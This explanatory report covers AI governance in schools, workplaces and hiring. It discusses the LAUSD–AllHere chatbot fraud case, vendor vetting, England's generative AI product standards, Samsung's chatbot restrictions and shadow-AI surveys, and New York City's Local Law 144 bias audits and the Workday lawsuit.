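In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged Smith-Griffin with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that she told investors AllHere had earned about $3.7 million in 2020, when it had earned about $11,000. It also alleges that she claimed New York City's and Atlanta's school systems as customers, though neither had a contract, and that she obtained nearly $10 million from investors. *Woman Charged With AI Education Firm Fraud Spending on Wedding* (Lee, 2024) reports that she pleaded not guilty. In April 2025 she was in talks with prosecutors to resolve the case. Law360's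 *USA v. Smith-Grffin* lists no plea agreement or verdict since.

The FBI searched Carvalho's home and office in February 2026. Law enforcement sources linked the investigation at least partly to AllHere, according to *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation* (Blume, 2026). Carvalho resigned on June 21. Prosecutors had not charged him by then, and he denies wrongdoing.

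Agents also searched a Florida property that reportedly belonged to Debra Kerr, a saleswoman who had worked with AllHere and had known Carvalho since he ran Miami's schools. She said in the bankruptcy proceedings that AllHere owed her a $630,000 commission on the Los Angeles deal, according to reporting cited in *2 years after $3 million deal with bankrupt chatbot firm* (Ding and Watson, 2026). That is more than a tenth of the contract's full value. Her son, who worked for AllHere, had pitched its technology to the district's leaders. As of June, Kerr faced no charges either. Carvalho has denied any personal part in choosing the company.

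### Which check failed

The first failure was in choosing the vendor. Experts told Education Week (2024) that the district had not clearly defined the problem it wanted to solve, picked an inexperienced company and set too ambitious a timetable. Los Angeles could have discovered the company's inexperience without uncovering a fraud, by asking AllHere for the names of districts that already used a chatbot of this size and calling them. Whiteley said the company had never built anything like Ed.

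The fraud would have been harder to find. AllHere's investors had more reason than the district to study its accounts, and prosecutors say the investors and an outside accountant discovered the discrepancy by accident. But a buyer can protect itself against a vendor's collapse without knowing the cause. If Los Angeles had paid in stages, as Ed passed tests with real families, it would probably have lost much less than $3 million.

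If Whiteley is right, the data problem was a failure to test. The contract required AllHere to follow the district's security policies and barred it from storing pupil data abroad without written consent, although that wording might not cover foreign servers that processed data without keeping it. Someone with access to the system could have typed "Hello" and examined what Ed sent out, a test that would have taken minutes and required no judgement about the quality of an AI model.

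An approved list like Chicago's would probably not have caught any of these problems if approval had rested on a signed data agreement and a completed questionnaire. AllHere had already accepted similar terms, and a company that did not understand its own data flows could have answered a questionnaire wrongly in good faith. A network block would have made no difference, because Ed was the district's own project. Chicago's pilot reviews would have had a better chance, since they take place several times while a tool is in use. If approval had taken 18 months, the company might, by luck, have failed before the process ended.

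Carvalho promoted Ed at national conferences alongside its maker, so an employee who found a serious fault would have had to challenge the superintendent's best-known project. In an interview for *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026), Rachel White, who studies superintendents at the University of Texas at Austin, recommended involving several people in vetting and making contract decisions openly. Having several reviewers helps only if at least one of them does not report to the project's sponsor.

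Carvalho promised a task force to examine what had gone wrong (Los Angeles Times, 2024), but by March 2026 the district had announced nothing about the task force's work. The district blocked generative AI that September, which surprised school board members who had just begun meeting to write a policy. They plan to meet until April 2027.

### Who has the capacity

Los Angeles is far larger than most districts and still failed to vet one chatbot. Smaller districts deal with the same vendors but have fewer staff. Allentown's superintendent, Carol Birks, told Stateline that the onus falls "entirely back on the individual school district". She said state guidance on vetting would help, even though her own district has built up strong expertise.

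The number of products makes this worse. According to a report by the education software company Instructure, cited by Stateline, the average district has 3,001 digital tools available, but the average student or educator uses only four. Not all of these tools contain AI, but vendors can add it to any of them. If a district spent two hours a year rechecking each tool, one year's checks would take one person more than three years. Removing tools that nobody uses would improve safety with less work than reviewing them.

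CRPE, a research group that studies public education, tracks districts that adopted AI early. Its database for the 2025–26 school year covers 79 of them.

| Early-adopter districts that publicly report | Previous year | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| AI guidance | 65% | 78% |
| AI training for teachers | 63% | 86% |
| support for teachers' AI tools | 70% | 77% |
| support for students' AI tools | 58% | 63% |

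CRPE chose these districts because they publish their AI plans, so the national figures are very likely lower. Even in this group, about one in five has published no guidance. The database also grew from 40 districts to 79, so some of the change comes from the added districts. CRPE's figures do not show how many districts test a tool before pupils use it, which would be a better indicator of safety than whether a policy exists.

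More than half the states have issued AI guidance for schools. Pennsylvania, for example, tells schools to find out who controls the data entered into a tool, keep a person involved when AI helps with grading or discipline, and assess whether pupils do better. Illinois published its guidance on June 30, 2026, because a 2025 law required it. Such guidance gives districts good questions to ask, but it doesn't provide the staff to judge the answers. The federal Department of Education has offered little guidance on buying AI.

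States can also do some of the vetting once for all their districts. California has a standard privacy agreement that vendors sign, and districts can search a database to see who has signed it. This spares a small district from negotiating its own terms. However, it covers only privacy, the part of vetting that districts already do best. When reporters asked about Ed in 2024, California's education department said that it did not oversee the use of AI in schools and could not decide which programs a district used.

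The Federation of American Scientists wants states to go further. It proposes that, for high-risk uses such as discipline or special education placement, vendors disclose error rates and results for different groups of pupils, and districts publish an impact assessment before signing a contract. It also proposes rights to audit the vendor and limits on sending data abroad. A public assessment could have exposed Ed's problems if someone outside the district had done the testing. Without outside testing, a vendor could complete the assessment as easily as a security questionnaire.

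### England's product standards

England puts more of its requirements on the product. The Department for Education, which is responsible for England's schools, published safety expectations for generative AI products in January 2025. It revised them in January 2026 as *Generative AI: product safety standards*, adding sections on children's thinking, emotions and mental health. The standards are addressed mainly to companies that make or supply AI products for schools and colleges. They include much that American reviews leave out:

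| Area | What the product should do |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Block harmful content throughout a conversation, including on a pupil's own phone when the pupil uses a school account |
| Monitoring | Alert school staff to harmful use and to signs that a pupil may be at risk |
| Cognitive development | Encourage pupils to attempt the work before giving them full answers |
| Emotional and social development | Avoid presenting itself as a person or encouraging emotional dependence |
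| Mental health | Detect signs of distress and direct the pupil to human help |
| Manipulation | Avoid flattery and other techniques that keep pupils using it |
| Testing | Undergo tests with a realistic range of users, and again before a new version or model goes live |

The standards also cover privacy, security and intellectual property. A school's supplier is responsible for assurance even when only the maker of the underlying model can meet a requirement. An English school can therefore put its questions to one company, although a small supplier may know little about how that model was trained.

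The standards are guidance and create no new legal duties. Some overlap with existing duties on schools or suppliers, such as those in data protection law and the statutory safeguarding guidance, which requires schools to have suitable filtering and monitoring. A company can ignore the section on flattery without breaking the law. Schools can refuse to buy from that company, but they first have to find out that it ignored the section.

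Schools will find it difficult to check whether a product meets the standards, because the standards do not set up a government test. Almost every supplier will say its product detects distress, so it is more useful for a head teacher to ask how many distressed pupils it misses and how often it raises a false alarm, as with the sepsis alert in Michigan. Some requirements also conflict, since software that watches for distress has to analyse what children write. A cautious setting could also send a counsellor dozens of alerts a day.

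Even so, England's approach gives schools a better starting point than a list based on data agreements. The department describes the harms that matter to children and asks suppliers to design against them, so thousands of schools don't each have to identify them. It could make the standards more effective by testing products centrally, as NHS England could with note-takers. The tests could use simulated conversations with pupils. Districts in Chicago or Allentown could also use the published results if vendors sold them the same version. The standards would still not cover chatbots that pupils use at home on their own accounts, which are also outside Chicago's network.

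## Employers' approved tools and the tools staff use anyway

Employers have more control over staff than schools have over what pupils do at home, because they can dismiss people who break the rules. Samsung Electronics threatened to do this over chatbot use in 2023. That April, its chip division found three cases of engineers uploading confidential material to ChatGPT, including source code and meeting minutes, according to Jo (2023), in *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak*. The division told its staff to stop using generative AI for work. Samsung's phone and appliance division then banned it on company computers from 1 May, and told staff not to enter company information into chatbots on their own devices.

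In a memo reported by The Japan Times (2023), Samsung warned that AI companies kept the data on outside servers, where it would be hard to retrieve or delete, and that other users might end up seeing it. These fears were reasonable, because OpenAI saved ChatGPT conversations and trained its models on them by default, and had only introduced a way to opt out that April. It was unclear whether any of Samsung's code had reached other users.

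OpenAI began selling a business version of ChatGPT in August 2023, but Samsung continued to restrict outside tools and steered staff towards Gauss, its own AI system. In April and May 2026, Samsung tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with 2,500 employees. Digital Today reported that Samsung would give access only to staff who had completed security training. The phone and appliance division allowed all three tools alongside Gauss from 12 June, according to *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (Nam, 2026). The chip division had not yet set a date. On 21 June, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced access for every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea, which would include the chip engineers there.

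Samsung wanted staff to work and make decisions faster. When it opened access, it was still planning a security framework and detailed policies for different jobs, according to Herald Business's *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*.

### How the controls work

The most basic control is the company account. Staff usually reach an approved tool through single sign-on, which lets them use one company login for many applications. This lets the employer see who uses the tool and cut off people who leave. But IT and security staff surveyed for 1Password's *The Access-Trust Gap* (2025) said that on average only 66% of their company's applications were behind single sign-on. In the same survey, 38% of employees said they had accessed a former employer's accounts, data or applications after leaving.

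The account an employee uses also determines which contract applies, as in Chicago's schools. A business contract typically stops the vendor from training models on the customer's data and limits how long the vendor may keep it. Nick Tripp, Duke University's head of information security, told 1Password that if someone uses a tool without an agreement, "there's no protection for us". Staff can lose that protection even with an approved product by using its free version. BlackFog (2026), a security company, surveyed 2,000 British and American employees and found that 34% used free versions of tools their company had approved.

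Employers can also block websites. The office network, or software on a company laptop, checks each web address against a list of AI services and blocks the ones the employer has banned. Company and personal accounts on the same site can share an address, so some employers also inspect the sign-in and admit only company accounts. As in schools, these controls miss personal phones and AI features inside approved software. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), which studies critical infrastructure, lists personal accounts and built-in features among the reasons employers lose track of what staff do with AI.

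A data-loss filter checks text before it leaves a company computer. It can easily recognise some confidential data, such as payment card numbers, which have a standard length and a check digit that rules out nine in ten random numbers. Source code and meeting minutes, which Samsung's engineers uploaded, have no such format. The filter can look for confidentiality labels or for passages copied from documents it has on record, but it may miss a meeting summary that an engineer writes in new words.

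Filters also block harmless prompts. Suppose staff at a hypothetical company send 100,000 prompts a day, and 1% of them contain secrets. A filter that catches 80% of those and 2% of the rest would block 800 risky prompts and 1,980 harmless ones every day. Staff whose harmless prompts keep getting blocked have a good reason to use an AI tool on their phones instead.

The last control is a rule that staff apply themselves, based on the type of data. A company might allow public information in any tool, internal documents only in approved tools, and trade secrets in none. This rule works on phones too, but only if staff know about it. In 1Password's survey, 16% of ordinary staff thought their company had no AI policy, compared with 6% of IT and security staff. Another 11% of ordinary staff did not know what the policy was.

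### How much use escapes

Surveys of unapproved use disagree widely. Besides those from 1Password and BlackFog, two others are often quoted, one from Cybernews, reported in the Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, and one from Resume Now, which sells a tool for writing CVs.

| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password, 2025 | 5,200 office workers in six countries | Has used AI applications the employer had not bought or approved | 27% |
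| BlackFog, November 2025 | 2,000 employees of British and American companies with more than 500 staff | Uses AI tools the employer has not sanctioned | 49% |
| Cybernews, August 2025 | 1,003 American employees | Uses AI tools the employer has not formally approved | 59% |
| Resume Now, May 2026 | 1,020 American workers | Has used AI tools they found and signed up for themselves | 76% |

Random error explains very little of this spread, since it is only about three percentage points either way in a survey of 1,003 people. Differences between countries don't explain it either, because 1Password (2025) put the American figure at 25%, less than half what Cybernews found in the same country and year.

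Question wording matters much more. Resume Now's 76% includes people whose employers have no rules on AI, people whose employers expect them to use free chatbots, and the 16% who use their own tools "rarely". Only 43% used them at least a few times a week. Some answers are hard to reconcile, because 28% said they did not use AI at work but only 24% said they never used their own AI tools for work. Cybernews counted any tool without formal approval, but only 10% of its respondents said their employer strictly prohibited such tools. Many of the 59% were therefore probably not breaking a rule.

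The samples differ too. Cybernews surveyed people online, according to EMARKETER's *Employee data most at risk from unapproved AI use*, and online samples may include too many people who like trying new software. More than a third of 1Password's respondents worked in IT or security. They may know better than other staff which tools are approved, or be less willing to admit using unapproved ones.

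Several of the companies behind these figures profit from alarm about unapproved AI. IT Brief UK's *BlackFog launches ADX Vision to combat rising shadow AI risks* (2025) reported that BlackFog cited its own 49% figure in support of a product it launched in December 2025 to monitor unapproved AI. TechIntelPro reports a higher figure, 80%, from UpGuard, another security company. But commercial interest can't fully explain the figures, because 1Password also sells software for controlling access and has the lowest figure in the table, while the highest comes from a company that sells help with CVs.

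*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and KPMG, deserves more weight. KPMG sells advice on AI, but the study was academic and much larger, with more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to the university's page. Among workers who used AI, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) quotes the study's finding that 44% had used AI in ways that broke their employer's policies.

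These percentages leave out the 27% of workers who never used AI. As shares of all workers, they are roughly

0.73 × 0.44 ≈ 32% who had broken a policy, and
0.73 × 0.70 ≈ 51% who used free public tools.

The first figure leaves out use that no policy covers, and the second includes free tools that employers allow, so the true share of workers using unapproved tools was probably between a third and a half. It may have been lower in rich countries, where fewer people used AI at work.

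The researchers collected those answers around the end of 2024, and AI use has grown since. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, October 2026) reported that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. A Lenovo survey of 6,000 people at large employers, covered in HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*, found that between a fifth and a third used AI outside the IT department's oversight. Even a government report, Jobs and Skills Australia's *Our Gen AI Transition*, relies on private surveys from 2024, which found that 21% and 27% of workers used AI secretly. Secret use is a narrower category than unapproved use, because a manager may know about an unapproved tool.

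These surveys all count people, but how much AI work an employer's controls cover depends on how much of it goes through approved tools. Suppose half of a company's staff use unapproved tools and everyone does the same amount of work with AI. If those staff do a tenth of their AI work in unapproved tools, the controls still cover 95% of the company's AI work. If they do nine-tenths there, the controls cover 55%. Executives may not know which case applies to them. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 90% of executives were confident that they could see which AI tools their organisation used, yet 52% of employees admitted using tools without approval.

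### Why staff go around the rules

Staff may use unapproved tools because the ones their employers offer are poor, late or missing. Resume Now found that 28% of workers got no AI tools from their employer and another 24% got only free or public ones. In the Cybernews survey, 52% had approved tools, but 33% said those tools fully met their needs. BlackFog found that 63% of employees thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company had approved no alternative. Respondents may be justifying what they already do, but their answers are consistent across surveys.

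The 34% who used free versions of approved tools are harder to explain this way, because the approved version was presumably at least as good. Some may have lacked a paid licence, or stayed signed in to a personal account out of habit. Giving everyone a licence would help these staff more than choosing a better product.

The other explanation is that the rules are unclear or that managers ignore them. In the Melbourne study, 56% of workers who used AI had used it without knowing whether their employer allowed it, and only 40% of employees said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Cybernews found that 57% of those using unapproved tools said their direct manager knew and supported it. It also found that 93% of executives and senior managers used unapproved tools. BlackFog found that 69% of top executives put speed ahead of privacy or security, compared with 37% of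 administrative staff.

But many people know the rule and break it anyway. Most employees who told 1Password they had downloaded applications without permission gave convenience or productivity as the reason, and very few said they hadn't known they needed to ask. That question covered all software, not just AI. UpGuard found that 68% of security leaders, who presumably understand the rules, used unauthorised tools. It also found that employees with AI safety training were more likely to use them, though the training probably didn't cause this, since employers may train the staff who use AI most.

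Some staff use unapproved AI tools because they don't know the rules, and others because the approved tools don't meet their needs. Clearer rules would help the first group but would do little for someone with a deadline, no adequate approved tool and a manager who has already agreed to an unapproved one. In practice, that manager has more authority over which tool the person uses than the security department that wrote the approved list.

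### Whether bans fail and better tools help

Security companies and consultants often say that bans make matters worse. DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* argues that when employers refuse their staff AI, staff turn to tools the employers can't control. In HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*, an Okta executive says that bans push use further out of view.

The Melbourne study concludes that bans on generative AI may be ineffective. Among workers whose employers banned it, 67% had uploaded company information or copyrighted material to public tools, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy.

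The figures don't establish that conclusion. Companies with more secrets are more likely to ban AI, and their staff have more confidential material to upload. The percentages are also shares of people who use AI. If a ban persuades cautious employees to stop using it, those who continue will be the most willing to break rules, so the percentage rises even if fewer people upload anything. On these figures, a ban that cut the number of AI users by more than 51% would reduce the number of people uploading, because 33 ÷ 67 is about 0.49. The study can't show whether bans have that effect.

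There is also little evidence that a good approved tool reduces unapproved use, and there appears to be no controlled study. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of AI users used free tools and 42% used their employer's, so at least 12% used both. The survey doesn't show whether these people would have used free tools more without their employer's.

A large employer could test fairly cheaply whether providing an approved tool reduces the use of other AI services. It could give the tool to half its departments, chosen at random, and to the rest three months later. In the meantime, it could compare the two groups' traffic from company computers to other AI services and ask staff anonymously what they use on their phones. Samsung's trial with 2,500 employees was large enough for such a comparison, though the company has described it only as a test of which services worked and which ones staff preferred.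 Until someone runs this experiment, providing a decent tool is still probably the better choice, because a contract covers any work that moves to it.

### Whom the controls protect

An employer's controls mainly protect its data and limit its liability. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites an IBM study in which one organisation in five had suffered a breach because of unapproved AI, and organisations with a lot of it paid $670,000 more per breach on average. Unapproved AI may not have caused the extra cost, since organisations that fail to control AI may also have weak security in other ways.

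Customers and employees benefit when their records stay inside the company. BlackFog found that 27% of employees had shared staff data, such as names, pay or performance, with unapproved tools. About half had connected AI tools to other work systems without approval. These connections will matter more as agents start to act through company accounts.

But the controls do little about how AI affects people outside the company. A data-loss filter checks what an employee sends to a chatbot, but usually only the employee checks the answer. In the Melbourne study, 66% of workers who used AI had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI. An insurance clerk could use an approved tool, under a good contract, to write a letter that wrongly refuses a claim, and none of the controls described above would stop it.

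1Password reports that 19% of North American employees had shared employee data, such as performance reviews, with AI. Using an approved account keeps a review confidential but doesn't ensure that it is fair. Hiring software poses a similar risk to job applicants, and some governments have written separate rules for it.

This focus partly reflects who is in charge. According to HRD, research by SHRM, an association of personnel managers, found that legal and compliance departments usually lead AI governance, and that 52% of organisations do not involve HR directly or collaboratively in their AI strategy. Lawyers naturally look first for risks to the company. They could also address harm to others by approving uses as well as tools. For example, an insurer might allow AI to summarise a claim but require a test on past claims before anyone uses it to recommend refusals. Emory did something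 similar when it tested drafted replies on 200 patient messages.

### The cost of blocking too much

A ban also does harm by denying staff useful tools, though nobody reports this as a security incident. Jobs and Skills Australia cites a 2024 government trial of Microsoft Copilot in which 69% of participants reported saving time or working faster, and 61% reported better work. These are participants' own estimates, and the agency warns that such evidence tends to come from early adopters. Even a much smaller benefit would add up over the three years in which Samsung restricted outside tools.

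Some employees lose far more than a little time when they can't use AI. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) describes interviews with 40 blind and low-vision software professionals. All had used generative AI, and 25 used it every day. One said that finding a mistake in 1,000 lines of code with a screen reader could take a whole day, but that he had used ChatGPT to find missing parentheses on line 998. Others used AI to describe charts and screenshots that they would otherwise have asked a colleague about. One had lost projects after telling clients he was blind, and AI helped him keep his blindness private.

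An approved list can exclude these workers even without a ban. Many found ChatGPT hard to navigate with a screen reader because its answers lacked headings, while Gemini's had them. Updates also broke working features. A company that approves a single chatbot after a security review may therefore have chosen one that some staff can't use properly. Employers could ask disabled staff to test a tool before approving it, and quickly grant exceptions to those who need a different one.

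## New York City's hiring law: making employers publish bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is meant to protect job applicants. It requires employers to have their hiring software checked for bias every year and to publish the results. The City Council passed the law in 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on July 5, 2023.

### What the law requires

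New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city. Such a tool uses machine learning or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Rules from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) narrow this definition considerably. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

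The law applies if an employer combines a software score weighted at 40% with a recruiter's rating and a test result weighted at 30% each. It does not apply if all three have equal weight, although the software score may still determine who gets an interview in many close cases.

An employer that uses a covered tool must do the following:

- **Audit:** An independent auditor must have audited the tool within the past year. The auditor cannot have helped to build, sell or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.
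- **Publication:** The employer must post a summary on the jobs section of its website, with the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each group.
- **Notice:** The employer must tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. A notice on its website is enough.

The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, if one is available. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to opt out, but the rules do not require employers to provide an alternative.

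Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

### The impact ratio

The audit measures bias with the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

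If a tool advances 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For tools that score applicants, they use the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants instead of the share that advances.

American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may be discriminating. A low ratio is a reason to investigate but does not prove discrimination, since the groups may differ in relevant qualifications. Ratios are also erratic for small groups. In one of the city's examples, a tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor may leave out groups that make up less than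 2% of the data. This avoids misleading figures, but the audit may then give no ratio for Native American applicants.

The ratio does not measure whether a tool can identify good workers. Software that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 in a large audit, and an app that was equally wrong about everyone would score exactly 1. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes an AI interview app that gave a reporter six out of nine for English, although the reporter had answered its questions only in German.

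Comparing how many men and women score above the median can also hide a gap among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, of whom 16 are men and four are women, then 4% of women and 16% of men get interviews, a ratio of 0.25.

The law also doesn't require audits to cover age or disability. Consumer Reports mentions a tutoring company that settled a federal case over software that allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. A Local Law 144 audit would not have compared older applicants with younger ones.

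### Why silence is hard to interpret

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. The students may also have missed hard-to-find pages, and they did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent by email.

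Even a perfect search would not have revealed how many employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit might use no hiring software, or might have decided that its software influences hiring too little for the law to cover it. It might also still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit it prefers to hide. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell compliance from violation.

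The compliance rate could fall anywhere in a wide range. If 20 of the 373 employers without an audit used a covered tool, then 18 of 38 covered employers had complied, or 47%. If 200 did, the rate would be 8%. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because it depends on how recruiters weigh a score in private.

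Employers also have a reason not to publish, because a ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency build a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for not publishing at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day), but a lawyer who thinks a fine is very unlikely may reasonably advise a client not to publish. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 in two categories, although it may have stopped using the tool in the city.

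### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, though the law would not cover all of that software.

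Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios among 386, or about 2.3%. The two results look contradictory, but much of the difference comes from counting audits in one case and ratios in the other. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations. If each had an independent 2.33% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance that at least one did would be

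1 − (1 − 0.0233)²³ ≈ 42%.

It would therefore be wrong to conclude that hiring tools became much more biased within a year or that more than half of them discriminate.

Missing data are a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 applicants known to be Black and 50% of the most selected group, which gives a ratio of 0.90. If another 100 applicants did not state their race, and all of them were Black and rejected, the true rate would be 45 ÷ 200 = 22.5% and the ratio 0.45. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were unknown, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. The figure was 28% when they assumed instead that the unknown applicants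 had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

Some audits reveal almost nothing about the employer that posted them. The rules allow an auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which helps those with few applicants. But each employer may set its own cut-off, and a reader usually cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Audits of HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share some underlying results. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. In at least one of these, the auditor generated the scores with a random number function, so the audit did not measure how the tool treats people.

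### What the State Comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's summary, DCWP had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also called 311, the city's information line, to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of those calls never reached DCWP.

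Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, and that DCWP had found the 32 companies in publications from Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers that had posted audits. The review could therefore find faults in published audits, but not employers that had ignored the law altogether.

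DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. Complaints are a poor guide to compliance because applicants rarely know that software rejected them, let alone how much weight the employer gave it, and most of the test complaints got lost.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year and consult the city's technology office. But according to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

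WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since increased DCWP's budget and staff, and that the agency has a new division for research and analytics. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions one of his early priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. More staff would help with the failures that the Comptroller described, but they would still have to apply a definition that lets employers argue that their tools aren't covered.

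### *Mobley v. Workday*

Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, although most of them rent their hiring software. A federal lawsuit in California may establish when the vendor is also liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday, which sells software for managing staff and recruitment, in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). Mobley says that Workday's screening tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

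American discrimination law mainly covers employers, employment agencies and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let a case against Workday proceed on the theory that the company acts as an agent when employers delegate the rejection of applicants to it. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed people with similar age claims to join, and more than 15,000 have. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026).

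On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to reject wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). It says that two companies built the three features in dispute, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age group. The hearing is scheduled for March 9, 2027, according to Mills (*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026). No court has decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

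Workday's point about configuration is serious, because one employer's cut-off can exclude a group that another employer's would not. But if courts accept it as a complete defence, an applicant could have nobody to hold responsible, because the employer could tell New York that the software is only one factor among several while the vendor tells the court that the employer made the decision.

### Duties on employers elsewhere

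Other governments also put duties on organisations that use hiring software, but the laws below do not require them to publish an independent audit.

| Place | Main duties on the employer | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Avoid AI that has a discriminatory effect; tell employees about its use | January 2026 |
| Connecticut | Tell applicants and employees what the tool is for and what data it uses | October 2027 |
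| California | Avoid discriminatory tools; keep their data for four years | October 2025 |
| Colorado | Give notice, explain adverse decisions and offer human review | January 2027 |
| European Union | Follow the maker's instructions, oversee and monitor the tool, keep logs and inform the people affected | December 2027 |

Illinois's law comes closest to regulating the harm itself, because an employer can break it by using software that has a discriminatory effect, whatever paperwork the employer has. The law also bars employers from using postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. But the state has postponed its detailed rules on notice, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

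Under Connecticut's law, using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim. According to Mills, this provision takes effect in October 2026, a year before the notice duties. The law also lets courts consider whether the employer tested for bias, as do California's employment rules. Such rules give employers a reason to test, whereas Local Law 144 can make testing look like a legal risk. California's privacy regulator has separate rules on notice and opting out, which start to apply to automated decisions in January 2027.

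Colorado has moved away from requiring employers to assess their tools. Its 2024 AI law would have required yearly impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The state postponed that law, then replaced it in May 2026 with the narrower duties in the table.

The EU divides responsibility for checking hiring software between its maker and its user. The AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, so the maker must assess it before selling it. Under Article 26, the user, or deployer, must assign competent people to oversee the system and must report serious incidents. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to move the date for hiring software to 2 December 2027, so there is no experience yet to show whether this division works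 better than New York's approach.

### Who should do the audit

One explanation for Local Law 144's poor results is that the city wrote it badly and hardly enforced it. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give it, and put all audits in one public database. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit before they use a tool. A simpler addition would be to require every large employer to state each year whether it uses such software. An employer that didn't respond would then be breaking the law, and an inspector could check a sample of those that answered "no".

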